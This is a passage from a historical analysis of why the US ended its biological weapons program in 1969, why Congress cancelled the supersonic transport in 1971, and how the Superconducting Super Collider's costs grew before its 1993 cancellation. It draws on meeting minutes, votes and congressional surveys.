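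Vannoy made a better argument, that a strict treaty limiting nuclear weapons might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. This was a serious point because the case against biological weapons relied heavily on the country having nuclear ones. Kissinger asked whether Wheeler would raise it with the president, and Vannoy said the Joint Chiefs' staff would recommend that he do so. The minutes of Wheeler's presentation three weeks later do not include it.

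The group had more trouble deciding what research to allow. Vannoy said that testing defenses required offensive weapons. Kissinger asked whether purely defensive research was therefore pointless, and Vannoy said yes. Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's office, suggested allowing research but excluding engineering development, the work that would make quick production possible. Nobody proposed a clearer distinction, and officials who later tried to limit research on dangerous pathogens had similar difficulty.

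On November 17 Kissinger gave Nixon four options:

1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons.
2. Keep only incapacitating weapons.
3. Keep only research, both offensive and defensive.
4. Keep only defensive research, with enough offensive work to guard against technological surprise.

Kissinger recommended the fourth, and told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

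### The meeting of November 18

The National Security Council met in the Cabinet Room the next afternoon for about an hour and three-quarters. Nixon opened by calling the subject "difficult and unpleasant" and said they had little real knowledge of it. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, then briefed the meeting. In his prepared notes, he described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as very limited. Nixon said, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs."

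Wheeler spent most of his presentation on chemical weapons, which he wanted for deterrence and retaliation. He said the biological program also had deterrent value, arguing that it was cheap, that failing to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could easily verify what an enemy possessed. But he said the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear response. Although he worried that a nuclear response might escalate, he gave the biological stockpile no definite role in retaliation.

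DuBridge questioned what the stockpile could add, since perhaps two weeks would pass before an attack took effect and another two before the country could retaliate, and scientists did not know how the agents would spread. After a short exchange about the British draft, Wheeler conceded. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said. He now asked only for a minimal defensive research program.

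Laird then said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them but continue research and immunization. He was more worried about losing chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He said that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too, and that "we are on the verge of losing our CW capability." Secretary of State William Rogers said soon afterwards that there was not much disagreement.

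Much of the remaining discussion was about presentation. Nixon wanted a simple statement within 48 hours, followed by a positive public announcement that would serve as "an example of the right leadership". He also suggested moving some of the work to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which he said "relaxes the scientists." The department could still supply the information the military needed.

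Wheeler probably found it easier to concede because Laird was prepared to defend chemical weapons. Nobody in the minutes proposed a bargain, but the Joint Chiefs gave up the biological program, which they cared little about, and kept the chemical weapons they valued, including the stocks in Germany.

### The announcement, and the toxins it left out

Nixon announced his decisions on November 25, just after meeting congressional leaders (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). He renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, limited research to defense, and left the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. He also supported the principles of the British draft treaty, but did not make his decision conditional on a treaty or on any Soviet concession.

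Nixon kept a stockpile of chemical weapons for retaliation, but pledged that the United States would not use them first and said he would ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) replaced the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) with "Chemical Warfare Program" and "Biological Research Program". This classified order also permitted research into offensive uses where defensive work required it, an exception that Nixon's public statement omitted.

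Neither the order nor the public statement mentioned toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Toxins act like chemicals and cannot reproduce, but the United States could make them in quantity only by biological means. DuBridge wanted to classify them as chemicals, as did Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff. That would have let the military keep them under the new policy if it found them useful.

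Kissinger ordered a study of the question on December 31. When the Review Group discussed it on January 29, 1970, he began by asking what a toxin was. He then asked whether another country could tell a purely defensive program from one that also developed weapons. Vannoy said it could not without fairly full inspection, and Kissinger asked what announcing defensive research would accomplish. McRae thought the absence of equipment such as spray tanks might be visible.

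The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of developing and stockpiling toxins, whether made biologically or chemically. The secretary of defense's office supported research into chemical manufacture. Nixon rejected both positions. The White House announced on February 14 that the United States would give up toxin weapons, and his February 20 order covered toxins made by either method.

Keeping toxins would have meant defending a technical distinction that even Kissinger had needed explained, and perhaps running a plant much like the one Nixon had just promised to do without. Giving them up was a small military loss, because the United States was making toxins only for research, and Wampler notes that the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin in the inventory deserved further work.

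### Why Nixon ended one program and kept the other

In public, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In a review of a history of the program, Issues in Science and Technology questions how well such reasons explain ending it at the height of its success. In private, officials relied on the narrower argument that these slow-acting weapons were poor for retaliation. They might still have suited an attacker who could choose when to strike, but all the agencies agreed that the United States should not use lethal biological weapons first. It could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which served as the substitute here, as missiles had for the nuclear aircraft.

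A desire to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons probably contributed to the decision, though the evidence is thinner. In October Kissinger asked whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed it could. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's who sent him studies of the subject, argued that the United States had little to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that others could copy. Kissinger described the low priority of the American program as "a form of tacit arms control". But he did not list discouraging other countries among the reasons for ending the program in the paper he gave Nixon on November 17.

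Laird wanted to save chemical weapons by separating them from biological ones, but he only partly succeeded. Mauroni writes that Congress and others continued to treat the two together, which severely hampered efforts to modernize the chemical stockpile.

Public image influenced the announcement. The next day, according to his chief of staff's diary, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this or other arms control successes, because he had lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. But if Nixon had wanted only public approval, he could have given up chemical weapons as well, since they had caused most of the outcry.

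The chemical program is the best available comparison, because it faced the same critics in the same year.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the scandals of 1968–1969 | Small | Large |
| Laird's view of their deterrent value | None | Necessary |
| Joint Chiefs' final position | Minimal defensive research | Keep the weapons |
| Nixon's decision | Renounce all use and dispose of stocks | Renounce first use and keep a stockpile |
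| Later history | No president revived the program | Reagan restarted production; George H. W. Bush cancelled the program |

Evidence about usefulness explains why Nixon gave up the biological weapons program and kept the chemical one. The chemical program survived because Laird, DuBridge and the Joint Chiefs all thought it useful for deterrence. Public pressure alone doesn't explain the choice, since it should have ended the chemical program first.

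When Nixon acted in 1969, criticism was growing and a new administration was in office. The country's nuclear arsenal and the delay before biological weapons took effect do not explain the timing, because the arsenal had existed for most of the program's life and the delay was nothing new. Laird asked for a review before the Okinawa leak, the British draft and the Senate vote, so those events did not cause it, though they may have hurried it or influenced its outcome. Dugway and Vietnam came early enough to have prompted the review.

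Budget pressure had very little to do with Nixon's decision. The weapons cost $7 million a year, and Wheeler cited their low cost as a reason to keep them.

Leadership mattered, but Defense Secretary Laird was perhaps more important than Nixon. By the time Nixon decided, the Joint Chiefs had stopped resisting the option he chose, and every other agency favored it. Another president given the same advice would probably have done much the same. Previous defense secretaries, however, had left the program running. If Laird had sided with the Joint Chiefs in 1969, Nixon would have faced a united Pentagon and might have settled for a smaller program, or for a promise of no first use like the one he made on chemical weapons.

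### The treaty and the secret Soviet program

By January 1970 Fort Detrick had cut its research program by about a third and its staff by about 15 percent. In July Laird sent Nixon plans to destroy the stocks and reduce biological research from around $20 million a year to $10 million. The Pentagon planned to give the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare the Army's biological laboratories at Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff. In 1971 the plant became a national center for toxicological research. New civilian work like this gave employees and local politicians less reason to fight the decision.

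In 1975 a Senate committee investigated a small store of biological agents and toxins that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. A presidential order had not ensured that every stock was found and destroyed, even inside the US government.

The Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to negotiate on biological weapons separately, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, but they may do defensive research. The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

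American officials had seen this weakness in the British draft. Kissinger noted in a November 1969 paper that the draft provided for no on-site verification, and that supporting it might weaken American opposition to unverifiable provisions in other agreements. At the October meeting, William Cargo of the State Department had said that verification would matter less if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that a country that had already limited itself could argue for the treaty for whatever gains it might bring. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration declined to sign a protocol that would have added monitoring and compliance measures, partly because it doubted that these measures could verify compliance.

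The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992.

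Critics of the 1969 decision can reasonably say that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint. The United States gave up its weapons without asking for anything in return, then joined a treaty with no means of detecting cheating, while the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history. Nixon had promised that American intelligence would keep watching foreign programs, but for years it failed to grasp the scale of the Soviet one.

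It is much less clear that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons while the United States still had its own, so the American arsenal had not prevented that work. Some Soviet officials also suspected that the United States had never stopped. According to Wampler, their suspicions drew on earlier statements by a retired American general and on an American defensive program that left room to investigate offensive uses, and the later revelations about the CIA's store probably gave the Soviets a further motive for their program. Officials who believed the United States had continued would have thought they were matching a secret American program rather than exploiting American restraint. Kissinger had identified the problem in January 1970, when he asked what the United States would gain by announcing a limit that outsiders could not check.

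The decision lasted, most likely because it had never depended on Soviet compliance. Nixon told the public that limiting American work to research would not leave the country vulnerable to a surprise attack by an enemy who ignored such limits. His advisers had assumed that the United States would answer a biological attack with other weapons, so evidence of Soviet cheating did not undermine their reasoning. Events in the 1980s partly tested this explanation. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk made American officials suspect Soviet cheating, Reagan persuaded Congress to let chemical weapons production resume, but neither he nor any later president revived the offensive biological program.

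That is a good defense of the halt as a decision about American weapons, but a weaker one of the halt as a way to reduce the danger from biological weapons generally, because the larger Soviet program continued in secret for about two decades. The treaty did not protect people from the accident at Sverdlovsk, and an American stockpile would not have done so either.

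## The supersonic transport, defeated in Congress in 1971

Three presidents in a row supported the supersonic transport, or SST, and Congress ended it against the wishes of the third. The program was civilian, and much of the argument over it took place in public hearings and votes, so we know more about who changed sides, and roughly why, than we do for the decisions of 1961 and 1969.

### A faster airliner than Concorde

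In early June 1963, Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. The next day, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better one. He limited the government's share of development to $750 million and expected manufacturers to pay a quarter of the cost. Manufacturers thought this was too risky, and the Johnson administration soon accepted 10 percent instead, according to *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974).

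Kennedy told Congress that three dangers might justify redirecting or ending the program: technical problems engineers could not solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates he used, had already found "no economic justification for an SST program", according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of scientists' part in the dispute.

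Air friction heats an aircraft at high speed, so Concorde's aluminum skin limited it to about 1,450 miles per hour. The Americans chose titanium, which would allow 1,800 miles per hour, and eventually planned to carry 298 passengers, compared with Concorde's 128. They accepted that Concorde would reach the market first.

Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a wing that pivoted in flight. It would spread wide for more lift during takeoff and landing and sweep back for supersonic cruising. But the pivots and the structure around them weighed too much, so Boeing gave up the idea in 1968 and proposed a fixed wing in January 1969. Kennedy's plan had called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds, and the new design weighed 750,000, as much as a 747. Concorde and its Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, were both flying by the middle of that year, while Boeing had not begun cutting metal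 for a prototype.

### Booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft sends out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. A supersonic aircraft outruns these waves, and they pile up into a cone-shaped shock wave that trails behind it. People on the ground hear a bang as the cone passes over them. The cone follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, so people in a strip tens of miles wide across the country would hear the boom from a flight between New York and Los Angeles.

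Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the momentary rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Overpressure grows with the aircraft's size and weight and falls with altitude, so Boeing's weight problem would also make the boom louder. Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 pounds in cruise and 2 pounds during acceleration, and compared 2.5 pounds to thunder or an explosion at close range. Boeing's heavier design would produce about 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

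The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated civil aviation and ran the SST program, tested how much sonic booming the public would accept. For five months in 1964, it had military jets fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed eight times a day, at regular hours in daylight. The booms became stronger from month to month and averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. After 1,254 flights, residents had made 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster, and the government eventually paid about $218,000. In a final poll, 73 percent said they could learn to tolerate booms of that strength.

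About a quarter of those polled did not expect to get used to the booms, which were weaker than the SST's and never came at night. Officials could still read the poll as acceptance by a large majority. The FAA went on basing many of its market estimates on supersonic flights over land. In 1966 an unnamed administration official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

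### The reviews of 1969

When Nixon took office in January 1969, he ordered two reviews of the program. An interdepartmental committee under James Beggs of the Department of Transportation split the work among panels. One panel found Concorde's viability "very much in doubt" because of its noise, range and operating costs. Another doubted that the American aircraft could compete with ordinary jets. A third concluded that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable.

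Beggs wrote a summary so much more favorable than these findings that committee members objected. One of them was Lee DuBridge, the science adviser who also took part in the biological weapons review that year. He told the committee that the government should not subsidize something with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance".

The physicist Richard Garwin led the panel of outside experts that conducted the second review. The panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. It estimated that preparing the aircraft for production could cost $3 billion to $5 billion on top of the cost of the prototypes.

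By this time all three of Kennedy's dangers had come about. Nixon nevertheless announced in September that the program would continue, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. Kennedy's conditions gave a president reasons to stop the program but did not require it, and Nixon, who had to judge whether they applied, wanted the aircraft.

The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin congressman, got the committee's papers released by the end of October 1969. The White House refused to give him Garwin's report, calling it a confidential internal memorandum. It released the report only after a lawsuit, in August 1971, five months after the decisive votes.

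But secrecy does not explain why the program survived 1969. Members of Congress had the committee's damaging papers when they voted that autumn. The House still voted 126 to 64 against removing the program's funding, and the Senate voted 58 to 22 against another attempt to remove it.

### How the evidence became a public issue

After DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. In 1970 he described how the FAA had relaxed its specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also made the most quoted claim of the dispute, that one SST taking off would produce as much noise as 50 jumbo jets.

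Garwin was comparing the SST's 125 decibels with the 108-decibel limit for new subsonic jets. Each 10-decibel increase multiplies sound energy by ten, so a 17-decibel difference means about 50 times the energy. But people hear each 10-decibel increase as only about twice as noisy, so the SST would sound three or four times as noisy. FAA and NASA specialists therefore called the comparison misleading. Karl Kryter, who had devised the noise scale, thought both sides were technically correct, but he considered even a three- or fourfold increase unacceptable around airports where some people already found the noise unbearable.

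Other insiders were less willing to speak. DuBridge reversed himself in April 1970, explaining that the president had a broader view, and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." When Nixon asked Interior Secretary Walter Hickel for his opinion that July, Hickel replied with a letter questioning the aircraft's finances and its effects on the environment. The White House sent the letter back with the financial paragraphs marked for deletion, and Hickel took them out.

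William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory and had no inside information about the program, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the Harvard biologist John Edsall in March 1967. Shurcliff ran the league from home on evenings and weekends. It grew to about 4,000 members, and he built a machine in his attic to address their newsletters. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, drew maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes, and wrote a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. The league later gave substantial support to the Coalition Against the SST, which environmental groups formed in 1970 to lobby Congress.

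The coalition helped persuade fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the program, from Milton Friedman, who distrusted most government spending, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who wanted more of it. The coalition also answered the argument about local jobs. The Department of Transportation had sent members of Congress a map of the SST subcontracts each state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew another map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the SST than they would receive in subcontracts. Members of Congress could use his figures to argue on behalf of taxpayers.

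Claims about the stratosphere came late in the debate. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners could eventually raise the water content of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 percent. He warned that this might warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, estimated that the loss of ozone would cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, testifying for the program, replied that this was one person in 20,000 each year, and that anyone who moved from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, lost about as much protection from ultraviolet light.

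Later research supported the concern about ozone that witnesses had raised in 1970 and early 1971, but suggested they had put too much of the blame on water vapor. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, argued in 1971 that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could do far more damage. By the mid-1970s, *The Supersonic Transport* reports, the nitrogen oxides looked much more serious than scientists had thought in 1969, and the water vapor perhaps less so. Johnston also predicted that a fleet of 500 aircraft would halve the ozone within a year, a figure scientists were still reviewing when that history appeared.

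Supporters of the SST replied that Congress was voting on two prototypes and about 100 hours of test flights, which could not harm the atmosphere. That was true, and Train's council agreed. But supporters promised that the government would recover its money through royalties, which required sales of about 300 aircraft. Their economic case therefore depended on a large fleet that their environmental case left out.

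### From lopsided votes to narrow ones

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin had been trying to cut the program's funding since 1963. After one of these attempts failed in 1967, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, Boeing's home state, boasted that he could have taken half of Proxmire's nineteen votes if he had needed them. Magnuson and his colleague Henry Jackson chaired important committees and could reward or punish other senators.

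| Date | Chamber | Against the SST | For the SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate | 31 | 58 |
| October 1967 | Senate | 19 | 54 |
| December 17, 1969 | Senate | 22 | 58 |
| December 3, 1970 | Senate | 52 | 41 |
| December 8, 1970 | House | 174 | 213 |
| March 18, 1971 | House | 217 | 204 |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | 51 | 46 |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | 58 | 37 |

Support for the SST in Congress weakened during 1970. Boeing was ready to build, so the administration asked for $290 million, more than three times what Congress had provided the year before. On April 22, during the primary season of an election year, the first Earth Day brought environmental teach-ins to campuses and towns across the country. In May the House voted only 102 to 86 against deleting the money. Election opponents criticized sitting senators for their earlier votes for the SST, and some of those senators promised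 to change their position.

On December 3 the Senate deleted the whole $290 million. Five days later the House refused to agree, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on $210 million. Senators who opposed the SST then filibustered the entire transportation budget, and supporters twice failed to get the two-thirds vote needed to end debate. With the session about to end, Congress passed a stopgap law that funded the program at the $210 million rate until the end of March.

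In return for this three-month reprieve, opponents got a separate vote on the SST, so members could reject it without endangering the rest of the transportation budget.

On March 18, 1971, Sidney Yates of Illinois moved in the House to strike the program's remaining money for the year, $134 million according to LCV's *SST I* (1971), an environmental group's scorecard. The motion passed 217 to 204, according to the official Congressional Record (1971). The House then confirmed the decision in a roll call, which the Record printed as 216 to 203 and the database entry Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15* lists as 215 to 204. On March 24 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*.

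The first House count in March used a procedure, created by a 1970 reform, that let clerks record how each member voted. Until 1971, members could vote on amendments by walking past tellers, who counted them without taking names. The change may have helped Yates, since the SST was unpopular. But the House had also voted by name in December, on a motion to accept the Senate's cut, and the program had survived.

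Turnout and new members may have mattered more. Between December 8 and March 18, votes for the SST fell by only 9, from 213 to 204, while votes against it rose by 43. Many members were absent for the December vote, which came after the election, and a new House had taken office by March.

The SST's supporters made one more attempt. On May 12 the House voted to continue the program with $85 million that had been meant for closing it down. Some members who had opposed the SST in March now supported it, and one of them, John Myers of Indiana, cited Concorde and the balance of payments. A week later the Senate rejected the idea by 58 to 37, a wider margin than in March, and the House gave way.

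### Why pressure, jobs and Concorde were not enough

Nixon and the Washington senators won back some support, and the Senate's margin against the program fell from eleven votes in December to five in March. But in December, 18 Republican senators had voted against their own president's program, up from 5 a year earlier. Favors sway senators less when their constituents will remember the vote. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes and pressuring colleagues worked on minor issues, but not under "the full focus of national attention".

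The SST program employed about 14,000 people in March 1971, and the administration promised 150,000 jobs at full production in 1978. Only 4,800 of the existing jobs had been in Seattle the previous December. Boeing's workforce there had fallen from 101,000 to 55,000 in two years, mainly because airlines were not buying enough 747s and other jets. The economist Wassily Leontief expected the SST to create fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near term. Even supporters disagreed about using jobs to defend the program. Representative Hale Boggs of Louisiana, who spoke for it in the House, insisted that it was not a WPA, the make-work agency of the 1930s, and had to be justified as technology.

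Supporters also argued that stopping would waste some $860 million already spent. Wilmer Mizell of North Carolina told the House that cancelling would cost another $178 million, so for only $112 million more the country could have two aircraft. He was counting only one year's funding. William Cotter of Connecticut, who also voted for the program, put the cost of finishing the prototypes at $478 million. By that estimate, finishing would have cost $300 million more than cancelling, or $381 million more if opponents were right that cancelling would cost only $97 million. Paul Samuelson, the economist who had won the Nobel Prize the year before, told senators that if $800 million of past spending was a good reason to continue, $1.8 billion would soon be a better one.

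Concorde had helped prompt the program, and many members of Congress still cited it and the Tu-144 as reasons to continue. In March 1971 a group of unions and manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements that pictured a Tu-144 and announced international supersonic service. Supporters told the House that the Soviet aircraft would begin commercial flights that October, but it did not. A Tu-144 broke up in the air at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the type carried passengers for only several months in 1977 and 1978.

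Members of Congress had reason in 1971 not to treat Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 as foreign rivals, since neither seemed to threaten national security. Robert McNamara, as defense secretary, had expected no military need for an SST, and Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky turned against the program after officials told him the armed forces had no use for it. The risk was lost sales. The program's director warned that a successful family of European airliners, led by Concorde, could reduce the American share of the market outside the Communist countries by 15 percentage points, which would still have left the United States with 69 percent.

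Several members had doubted for years that Concorde would sell. In 1966 Clark MacGregor of Minnesota called its success speculation. Two years later H. R. Gross of Iowa suggested letting the British and French take the risk and copying the design if it worked. There was a precedent, since Britain had put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, and Boeing had then taken most of the market with its later 707. Don Edwards of California added in the 1971 debate that American policy would largely determine whether supersonic airliners had a world market at all. (Britain had its own doubts about Concorde but a treaty with France that made it hard to leave.)

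Airlines also had a substitute in the 747. It took about three hours longer to cross the Atlantic, but it carried more people, used about half as much fuel per seat and cost roughly half as much to buy. Cotter phoned several airlines before the vote and learned that 747s were leaving New York for London with nearly 100 empty seats.

### What members of Congress said afterwards

In early 1974 John Bell, a graduate student at Montana State University, wrote to 395 current and former members of Congress to ask why they had voted as they did. He contacted every senator who had taken part in at least two of three main votes, every House member who had changed sides, and a sample of House members who had not. His first questionnaire had ten questions and drew few replies, so he sent a shorter one to senators and House switchers who had not answered. He received replies from 134 people, of whom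 114 (29 percent of those he had contacted) said enough to be useful. Senators answered much more often than House members.

Consistent supporters of the SST wanted the United States to keep its lead in aviation, and several of them expected prototypes to settle the environmental questions. Most consistent opponents named the environment as a main reason, usually along with cost. Eugene McCarthy, the former Minnesota senator, thought that one or two good reasons seldom stop an established program but three usually put it in trouble. He counted three against the SST: technical difficulties, poor economics and damage to the environment.

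Bell contacted 51 members who had moved from support to opposition and got 19 usable replies. Most of the respondents still liked the idea of a supersonic airliner but thought it cost too much or mattered less than other needs. Senator Len Jordan of Idaho objected that the program would far exceed Kennedy's limit of $750 million. Representative Burt Talcott of California said he had switched "solely on the basis of better allocating Federal resources". A minority, including Senators Birch Bayh of Indiana and Richard Schweiker of Pennsylvania, gave environmental reasons.

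Yet when Bell asked members what had defeated the program, those on every side, including some who had switched because of the cost, gave much of the credit to environmentalists. The two answers can both be true. Environmental groups had made the SST a national issue, and members who then had to take a position may have found cost an easier reason to give, especially if they had praised the aircraft before.

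Nineteen people is a small sample, and they were explaining their votes at least three years later, after an oil crisis had made the aircraft's high fuel use look worse. Bell checked their answers against the floor debates. The members who had turned against the program and spoken in those debates, but had not replied to him, had all given economic reasons too.

His figures also show that the net shift among members who changed their minds was mostly in the Senate, where 19 had turned against the SST and only one toward it. In the House, 32 had turned against it and 31 toward it. The survey is therefore better evidence about the Senate's reversal than the House's, much of which came from new members and higher turnout.

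### Which cause ended the program

Most of the evidence against the SST had been known for years without stopping it. Officials knew about the boom and the weak economics in 1963, and by 1964 the Oklahoma City tests had shown how residents would react. Congress still funded the program in 1969, when it already had the critical reviews. The claims about the stratosphere were the main new evidence, and Train made them in the month when the House first came close to cutting the program. They were also the least certain, and probably mattered mainly because supporters could not rule them out.

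Budget pressure had also existed earlier. In 1967 MacGregor cited a coming deficit of $20 billion and lost the vote 89 to 30. But in 1970 the request more than tripled, while the economy was weak and the government was still paying for the Vietnam War. The SST needed its largest appropriation just as the environmental movement peaked.

Nixon kept the program going in 1969 against his own advisers' recommendation, and a different president might have ended it. Proxmire, Yates and Shurcliff fought it persistently but met only defeat until the public took an interest.

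It is harder to say whether the program would have survived if only the environmental campaign or only the cost problem had been absent. The margins were thirteen votes in the House and five in the Senate, so a fairly small influence could have been decisive, and several may have been. Bell concludes that neither environmental nor economic opposition was strong enough to defeat the program alone, and the evidence supports him. The Senate would probably have kept approving the money, as it had in 1969, if there had been no environmental campaign. Many of the members who switched would also have had no reason to do so if the aircraft had been cheaper and airlines had clearly wanted it.

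### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The sonic boom also led to a rule that lasted much longer than the program. The FAA proposed prohibiting civil supersonic flight over the United States in April 1970 and adopted the ban in 1973, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Cancelling the SST had stopped only an American aircraft, but the ban applied to all civil aircraft, so it also kept Concorde and the Tu-144 from flying supersonically across the country. The United States could therefore make foreign supersonic aircraft less useful, even though it could not stop other governments from building them.

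In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days (PolicyRisk, *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*). The agency missed that deadline and published a proposal in June 2026. The proposal would replace the ban with an interim noise standard, on the grounds that newer designs can fly supersonically much more quietly (FAA 2026). The public comment period closed on August 17, and DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in force on August 25. Trump's order also calls for final noise certification standards by June 2027, and a bill on supersonic flight is before Congress.

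The proposed limit on sonic booms is 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to Flying's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, or about a twelfth of the average boom over Oklahoma City in 1964. Boeing's SST would have produced 2 pounds per square foot in cruise, about 18 times the limit.

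## The Superconducting Super Collider, cancelled in 1993

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in October 1993, with more than a quarter of the main tunnel dug, although the president and a majority of the Senate still supported it. Its opponents could not point to harms comparable to the sonic booms, airport noise and threat to the ozone layer cited against the supersonic transport, and some of them praised the project's science.

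### A ring 54 miles around

Physicists wanted to use the SSC to find out what matter is made of. Their theory of particles and forces, the standard model, explained a great deal but rested on many arbitrary assumptions. In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a Congressional Budget Office study, Webre (1988) told Congress that physicists hoped to extend the theory by finding particles that had been predicted but not yet observed. The most sought-after was the Higgs boson, which would help explain why other particles have mass.

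Physicists make heavy particles by smashing lighter ones together, which turns some of the collision's energy into new matter. The SSC was designed to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a tunnel south of Dallas, with about 10,000 superconducting magnets to bend and focus them. Each proton would carry 20 trillion electron volts (TeV). The most powerful American machine, at Fermilab near Chicago, reached 0.9 TeV per beam. The quarks and gluons inside a proton share its energy, so only about a tenth of the 40 TeV in each collision would go into making anything new.

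By October 1993 contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel, according to *It's Over* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The project employed about 2,000 people in the area and was roughly a fifth complete. It had spent more than $2 billion, including $400 million from the state of Texas (Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*).

The SSC was so large partly because American physicists were competing with CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1983 CERN discovered the W and Z bosons, which carry one of the basic forces, and the Americans feared losing a field they had long dominated. Reagan's science adviser told the SSC's designers to be "bold and greedy". A panel had recommended an energy between 20 and 40 TeV. Then, in 1984, CERN decided to plan its own proton collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a tunnel it was already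 building. The Europeans thought they might reach 18 TeV, so a 20 TeV American machine would barely have beaten it. The historian Michael Riordan (2016) calls the SSC's energy of 40 TeV "mainly a political choice" that its supporters presented as a scientific necessity.

### From $4.4 billion to $11 billion

GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that the early cost estimates covered different periods and that some left out parts of the project, which makes them hard to compare. The usual starting figure is $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars, or $5.3 billion in the dollars the government would actually spend over the years of construction. By 1989 the estimate had risen to $5.9 billion, an increase that the Los Angeles Times' *Costly Super Collider Angers Panel* (1991) attributed to inflation. A senior Energy Department official said in 1989 that the department would build the SSC for $5.9 billion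 or not at all.

Webre had already given Congress reason to doubt such promises. Of the four accelerators the department built in the 1980s, two stayed on or near budget and two ran far over, one of them by 122 percent. The average overrun, adjusted for inflation, was 46 percent. An overrun of that size would have raised the SSC's cost to $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars.

The first large cost increase came from a redesign. Late in 1989 the laboratory concluded that the machine might not produce collisions at the intended rate, so it decided to widen the magnets' aperture, the opening through which the beam passes, and to double the energy at which protons entered the main ring. The changes reduced the technical risk but added about $2 billion.

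Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, suggested lowering the collider's energy from 40 to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1990 an expert panel unanimously rejected the reduction because its members wanted to be sure of finding the Higgs boson, or whatever played its role. A smaller machine would also have made it harder to justify building an American collider instead of joining CERN's project. In January 1991 the Department of Energy adopted a new cost estimate of $8.25 billion.

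The choice of site also added to the cost. The department chose Waxahachie, Texas, from 43 bids. Building beside Fermilab in Illinois would have let the project reuse land, equipment and an experienced staff. The department estimated the possible savings at $495 million to $1.03 billion, but it counted only physical facilities. Riordan et al., who included the value of the staff, estimate that the Texas site cost about $2 billion more. Texas had offered up to $1 billion, which offset some of this, though Illinois had approved money as well. The department could hardly have given one state a project of this size without a competition.

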